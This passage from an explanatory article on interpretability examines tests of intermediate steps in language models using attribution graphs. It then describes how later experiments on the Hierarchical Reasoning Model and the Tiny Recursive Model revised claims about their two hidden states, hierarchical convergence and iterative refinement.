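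A useful check is to copy more of the state. If we copy both coordinates in the gender example, the recipient becomes (2, −1) and the model writes "is" again. An effect is suspicious if it appears along a learned diagonal but vanishes when we copy the whole plane. For arithmetic, copying the entire state at the second factor avoids the problem, because the model itself produced the inserted vector.

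We should also run the same search on networks with random weights and for relations that the model almost certainly doesn't use. If the search can make gender control whether a verb is singular or plural, a high score for the product is weak evidence that the model uses the product.

### Tracing the steps with attribution graphs

The tests so far require us to guess an intermediate result in advance, but attribution graphs can suggest one. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic.

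Lindsey and colleagues first trained a replacement for the model's MLPs that uses 30 million features, similar to those of sparse autoencoders, instead of neurons. For each prompt, they kept the original model's attention patterns and added error terms for whatever the features failed to reproduce. They then built a graph of which features act on which others and on the output, removed weak connections, and grouped related features by hand.

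One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that bypasses the Texas features.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made the model output other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote capitals in general made it complete the sentence with something other than a capital. The researchers had chosen the labels and groups before measuring these effects.

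They then took the California features from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". Suppressing the Texas features and activating the California ones made the model answer "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the state to find the capital, but "Sacramento" is also the correct answer to the Oakland prompt. Features that already promoted "Sacramento" would give the same result, so the conclusion depends on whether the "California" label is accurate. Taking the California features from a prompt about the largest city in the state containing Oakland would distinguish the two explanations, since the answer to that prompt is Los Angeles. If those features still made the model answer "Sacramento" to the Dallas prompt, the model must have combined the state with that prompt's request for a capital.

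Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanism. The replacement model may also reach the same output as the language model by different means. Some of the tests are weaker than they look, because the method guarantees certain effects on features before the layer of the intervention. The researchers therefore rely most on changes in the language model's output.

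The fixed attention patterns are another limit. In one multiple-choice question, the model correctly picked 1945 as the year World War II ended. The graph traced the choice to features at the correct option but didn't show how the model had identified that option as correct. If the important steps in 2\*3+1= happen in attention, a graph could leave them out in the same way.

A graph may also show that we were looking for the wrong kind of step. Lindsey and colleagues report that separate circuits work out the last digit and the approximate size of the answer to an addition problem. If a model forms products the same way, no single feature needs to represent the whole product. For example, the recipient might be 3\*4+1, with the product 12, and the donor 7\*8+5, with the product 56. Copying the whole product should give 57, but copying only its last digit would turn the 12 into 16 and the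 answer into 17.

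## What happened when the plots of small recursive models were tested?

Later experiments overturned some of researchers' interpretations of these plots and narrowed others. The best-documented case is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence presented in June 2025. HRM takes a puzzle laid out as a grid and fills in every cell of the answer at once. It isn't a language model, but it repeats the same transformer layers many times, as looped language models do, and its developers interpreted its hidden states in much the same way. They released the model, so other groups could test those interpretations by intervening on it.

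### A fast module and a slow module

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, describe a design inspired by the brain, where some areas work on slower timescales than others. HRM has two modules, each a small transformer with its own hidden state. The fast module updates its state L at every step, and the slow module updates its state H only at every T-th step:

L ← f(L, H, x)

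H ← g(H, L).

Here x is the encoded puzzle. In the released model T is 2, and a segment consists of two such cycles, or four fast updates and two slow ones. The model then decodes an answer from H. It can run up to 16 segments, each starting from the previous segment's final states, so a segment is the nearest equivalent of a recursion step. Training compares the decoded answer with the correct one after every segment, but traces errors back only through the last update of each module.

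HRM has 27 million parameters and learned each type of puzzle from about 1,000 examples. It solved 55.0% of a set of very hard Sudokus (Sudoku-Extreme) and found the shortest path in 74.5% of large mazes (Maze-Hard). It also solved 40.3% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, where the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. Wang and colleagues attributed these results to the slow module handling abstract planning while the fast one handled detailed computation.

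### Three pictures of a hierarchy

Wang and colleagues ran HRM's two states at successive steps through the slow module and the output layer, then displayed each decoded grid. In a maze, HRM appeared to explore several paths at once and then remove the bad ones. In a Sudoku, digits appeared and disappeared as if the model were searching depth-first, following one choice until it failed and then backtracking. In an ARC puzzle, the grid improved bit by bit. The researchers worded these interpretations cautiously and left a definitive answer to later work.

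A decoded digit that changes and then changes back is weak evidence of backtracking. A depth-first search has to keep a record of its choices so that it can undo the latest one and try the next. If a model's decoded answer to 2\*3+1 went from 7 to 9 and back to 7, the model could have tried 9 and rejected it, or its hidden state could have moved in a circle without any such record.

The second picture plots how much each state changes per step. The changes in the slow state shrank steadily, while those in the fast state shrank within each cycle and jumped at the start of the next. Wang and colleagues call this hierarchical convergence and describe it as a sequence of separate computations that the slow module directs and the fast module carries out.

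But the update schedule can produce this sawtooth without any planning. Suppose each state is a single number, and the fast one moves halfway to the slow one at every step. If the slow number is 16 and the fast one starts at 0, the fast one changes by 8, 4, 2 and 1. If the slow number then moves to 23, the next changes are 4, 2, 1 and 0.5. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) also points out that the published curves came from a run with cycles of seven steps, whereas the experiments in the same paper as the curves used cycles of two. Even in the seven-step run, the slow state's changes stayed well above zero.

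The third picture compares how many dimensions the two states use. If λ(i) is the variance along principal component i, the participation ratio is

PR = (Σ λ(i))² / Σ λ(i)².

The participation ratio equals k if the variance is spread evenly over k directions. Over 100 Sudokus, the ratio was 30.22 for the fast state and 89.95 for the slow one. Wang and colleagues compare this with the cortex of mice, where the ratio is higher in areas that integrate information than in sensory areas.

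Wang and colleagues report an untrained control for only one of the three pictures, this one. With random weights, the ratios were 42.09 for the fast state and 40.75 for the slow one. So the design alone doesn't guarantee a gap, and training probably produced the one in the trained model. But the control is only one random network, and it can't show what the gap is for. Wang and colleagues call this evidence correlational.

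A simpler explanation for the gap is that the model decodes its answer from the slow state, so after training that state has to differ for every puzzle with a different solution. If the slow state settled on one point per puzzle, with all the points equally far apart, its ratio would be 9 for 10 puzzles and 99 for 100. The slow state's ratio did grow with the number of puzzles, while the fast state's stayed about the same. The untrained control network has no solutions to store, so its result fits this explanation as well as it fits a hierarchy of planning.

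### Does the model need two modules?

Wang and colleagues compared HRM with an ordinary transformer of the same size, which scored 21.0% on ARC-AGI-1. They attribute HRM's higher score to both the hierarchy and a mechanism that decides after each segment whether to continue, so the comparison doesn't show what the hierarchy contributes on its own.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested HRM in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). The researchers first confirmed that the model works, with a score of 32% on 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. To separate the effect of the two modules from that of the outer loop, which runs the segments, they replaced the modules with a plain transformer of about 27 million parameters and kept everything else. The transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM, although nobody had tuned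 its settings, and the two scored the same when run for a single segment. HRM also uses more computation than the transformer, which may explain part of the gap.

The outer loop mattered far more. Allowing one extra segment during training raised accuracy by 13 points, and going from one segment to eight doubled accuracy. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) removed the slow module and enlarged the fast one to eight layers, and the model performed about as well as the original.

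Since most of the pictures came from Sudokus, the ARC results alone don't settle the matter. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, therefore provide a useful comparison. They trained four other networks of similar size on Sudoku-Extreme and tested them on 500 puzzles:

| Network | Repeats its layers on the same puzzle | Puzzles solved, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
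| Recurrent transformer | Yes, 16 steps | 51.4% |
| Universal transformer | Yes, 16 steps | 48.4% |
| Plain transformer | No | 0.4% |
| GRU (an older recurrent design) | No | 0.0% |

The recurrent transformer has only one state, yet it slightly outperformed HRM on the same puzzles. This supports ARC Prize's conclusion, but the transformer's score may be a little inflated because it comes from the best of several saved copies, chosen by their scores on the test puzzles. After one more epoch of training, the same network solved only 32.6% of them.

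Jolicoeur-Martineau went further and built a simpler model, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). It uses one two-layer network in place of HRM's two four-layer ones, and traces errors back through a full round of updates. With 7 million parameters, it scored 85.3% on the mazes, 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, where HRM had reported 5.0%. For Sudoku, a 5-million-parameter version without attention worked best, though that version solved none of the mazes. Jolicoeur-Martineau then changed one feature of it at a time:

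| Version | Sudoku-Extreme |
|---|---|
| TRM | 87.4% |
| Separate networks for the two states | 82.4% |
| Seven states instead of two | 77.6% |
| One state instead of two | 71.9% |
| Errors traced back only through the last updates, as in HRM | 56.5% |
| HRM, for comparison | 55.0% |

TRM and HRM differ in many ways, so TRM's 32-point lead doesn't measure how much the hierarchy hurts performance. The fair comparison is between TRM and its version with separate networks, which scores 5 points lower. The table gives only one result per version, with no range over training seeds, so the experiment shows that separate networks are unnecessary but only suggests that they are worse.

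TRM keeps part of the original design. It carries two states from segment to segment, and it did much better with two than with one. It also still updates one state six times for every update of the other. The hierarchy may therefore help because it keeps the model's current answer separate from its intermediate work, which doesn't require one state to be a planner and the other a worker. The recurrent transformer's score shows that some designs don't need even this separation.

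### What the two states hold

Jolicoeur-Martineau argues that the slow state is the model's current answer in encoded form. The paper supports this with a Sudoku example in which the output layer decodes the slow state into the solution, but produces nothing like the solution from the fast state. Decoding the slow state proves little by itself, because the output layer is trained to decode only that state.

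Rodrigues and Kang tested the idea by activation patching. For 250 pairs of Sudokus, they replaced the model's slow state on one puzzle with its slow state on the other at the same step. A swap at step 4 lowered the share of correct cells by 60.6 percentage points, from 78.3%, and moved the output towards the other puzzle. Swapping the fast state lowered the share by only 2.3 points. The model still received the original puzzle at every later update, but it didn't recover the answer in the remaining segments. This is strong evidence that later computation on Sudokus uses the slow state, and that the model doesn't start the puzzle afresh in each new segment.

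The roles were different in mazes. Swapping in the fast state from another maze at step 4 or later lowered the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points, from 92.0%. Swapping the slow state had little effect before the last step, where it lowered the share by 26 points. Information about the route therefore seems to be in the fast state between segments. If the slow module were the planner in general, we would expect the slow state to carry the plan in both tasks. The results contradict the idea of a fixed division of labour, but the two states do have separate effects that researchers can manipulate.

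Their ablations are harder to interpret. Zeroing the slow state at only the last step lowered the share of correct Sudoku cells by 26.0 points, but zeroing it at every step lowered it by only 19.3. Losing more information shouldn't do less damage, so some of the effect probably comes from zeros being unusual values for this state. Zeroing the fast state at every step also lowered the share by 19.3 points, although zeroing it at any single step lowered it by less than 1. The model can apparently rebuild the fast state after losing it once, which fits the original idea that the fast module repeatedly resets its work.

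Rodrigues and Kang also trained linear probes on both states. The probes detected whether a digit broke the rule for its row, column or box with about 88% accuracy. Removing the directions that the probes used had about the same effect as removing random directions. A probe for whether a cell was correct scored 82.5%, but this means much less because HRM gets about 82% of cells right. A probe that always answered "correct" would score nearly the same.

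Rodrigues and Kang found no small set of important features with sparse autoencoders, either. Removing the 50 most active features from the Sudoku states lowered cell accuracy by 3.63 points, and removing 50 random features lowered it by 3.40. They conclude that the computation is spread over the whole state. But the most active features may not be the most important. In both cases, the model also continues from the autoencoder's reconstruction of the state, so reconstruction errors could cause much of both drops. Passing the state through the autoencoder without removing any features would show how much those errors lower accuracy.

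### Do later steps refine the answer?

ARC Prize trained HRM with up to 16 segments and then ran it on ARC puzzles with only one. It scored more than 15 points higher than a model trained and run with one segment. Running more segments at test time added little by comparison. The loop seems to help mainly by training the model to produce a good first answer.

In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) decoded TRM's answer after each recursion step and found the same pattern. On 400 puzzles, accuracy was 38.25% after the first step and 40.50% at the end, a gain equivalent to nine puzzles. Running the model beyond the four steps used in training didn't help. The same paper reports 40.00% for the full procedure in another experiment, so differences of half a point between steps mean little.

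Each of these figures comes from a vote over 1,000 rotated, reflected, shifted or recoloured copies of the puzzle. Without the vote, TRM's final accuracy was 29.25%. Voting can correct errors that further recursion would also have corrected, so later steps might contribute more when the model gets only one attempt. Measuring accuracy after each step without voting would show whether they do.

The ARC grids also can't show the model working out a puzzle's rule, because HRM doesn't see the example pairs at test time. According to ARC Prize, it receives only the test grid and a code for the puzzle, and has to learn during training which transformation goes with which code. TRM uses such codes too, and Roye-Azar and colleagues found that replacing them with a blank or random code reduced its accuracy from 40.00% to zero. This doesn't prove that TRM has merely memorised answers, since a person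 who saw a test grid without its examples would fail too. But the dependence on codes means that the incremental changes Wang and colleagues compared to hill climbing could at most show HRM applying a rule that its weights already contain.

HRM showed a similar pattern on mazes. In Rodrigues and Kang's tests, 24.7% of its paths were valid at step 0 and 88.7% were valid one step later, and the share then levelled off at about 93%. If HRM does explore several routes and discard the bad ones, it must do most of this in those first two steps.

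The studies disagree about Sudoku. Rodrigues and Kang report that the number of wrong cells fell steadily over 16 steps and describe HRM as iteratively refining a solution. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, also found a smooth decline when they averaged the error over all test puzzles. But on individual puzzles, the error dropped quickly at first, stayed flat for many segments, and then either fell suddenly to zero or never reached it.

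The average error can fall smoothly even if each puzzle is solved suddenly. Suppose 16 puzzles each have 32 wrong cells, and at every step a different puzzle goes from 32 errors to none. The average falls by exactly two cells per step, although no single puzzle improves gradually. A plot of the average therefore can't distinguish gradual refinement from a series of lucky jumps.

Rodrigues and Kang's other evidence for refinement has the same weakness. Freezing the slow state early in the run lowered cell accuracy by 9.1 points, while freezing it from step 4 lowered it by 2.0. This difference would appear if every puzzle improved a little at each step, but also if some puzzles were already finished and others weren't. They also copied slow states from late steps back to step 2 of the same puzzle, which raised cell accuracy by 0.6 to 0.8 points. A late state placed at step 2 has most of the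 run ahead of it, so the gain may only show that extra steps help slightly.

Both groups agree that the slow state persists and that more steps help on average. The single-puzzle curves suggest that, on a typical hard Sudoku, the model quickly improves part of its answer, stalls for a long time, and then abruptly solves the puzzle. "Refinement" describes the first stage reasonably well, but not the other two.

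### Settling on a wrong answer

The training method assumes that HRM reaches a fixed point once it has the right answer. Ren and Liu found that when HRM solved a hard Sudoku, later segments left the answer unchanged. They then tried very easy puzzles, with only one row or one cell blank. HRM kept the correct answer only about 75% of the time and sometimes failed to fill in a single missing digit.

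Ren and Liu suspected that the model had seen too few nearly finished puzzles to learn to keep a correct answer stable. When they added easier copies of the training puzzles, with some blanks filled in, the failures on easy puzzles disappeared and accuracy on hard ones rose from 55.0% to 59.9%. So this model has to learn to keep a correct answer stable, and stability on one kind of puzzle doesn't guarantee it on another.

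HRM can also settle on a wrong answer. In plots of the first two principal components, Ren and Liu saw some paths stop at a point where the decoded Sudoku still contained errors, and others stay there for a while before jumping to the solution. They tested this by starting the model from many different states around the correct and wrong points for one such puzzle. States closer to the correct point reached the solution in one or two segments, while those closer to the wrong point stayed there for many segments or never left. Small changes around the wrong point tended to create more violations of the Sudoku rules, which may be why the state stays there.

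They conclude that HRM is closer to guessing than to reasoning. As evidence, they show that it solves many more puzzles when given more attempts. Renaming the digits gives an equivalent puzzle, and a vote over nine renamed versions raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. Adding votes from ten saved copies of the model and training on the easier puzzles raised it to 96.9%.

The experiments are better evidence for false fixed points than for "guessing". Many imperfect solvers would benefit from several attempts and a vote. A depth-first search tries digits in order, so renaming them would change its route, and with a limited number of steps it might find the solution on only one route. The sudden drops don't rule out search, since a search can run for a long time before it finds anything. To test Wang and colleagues' original reading, we would have to compare the order in which HRM changes its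 digits with the order in a real depth-first solver.

The studies also differ on what the hidden state does when the model fails to solve a puzzle. Rodrigues and Kang looked at 200 Sudokus and found that the slow state settled in the 93 that HRM solved, with its steps shrinking from about 3.0 to 0.09, while the states in the 107 failures stayed scattered and kept oscillating. Ren and Liu describe some failures in which the state wanders and others in which it settles. Averages over all the failures could hide a minority that settle, and a few examples can't show how common those are. Counting the failed puzzles in which the state stops moving would resolve the difference.

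### How the plots helped

The original plots were useful mainly because they gave other researchers something specific to test. Wang and colleagues proposed that the two modules have different roles, that the state approaches a fixed point, and that the decoded grids show a search. The first two claims were precise enough to be proven wrong, and later experiments found where they failed.

The state-change curves gave even a critic, Jolicoeur-Martineau, a reason to doubt the shortcut of tracing errors back through only the last updates. Removing that shortcut made more difference to TRM than any other single change.

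Ren and Liu also relied on plots. The two-dimensional paths they plotted suggested that wrong answers can trap the model, and they could then test this idea by choosing where the model started.
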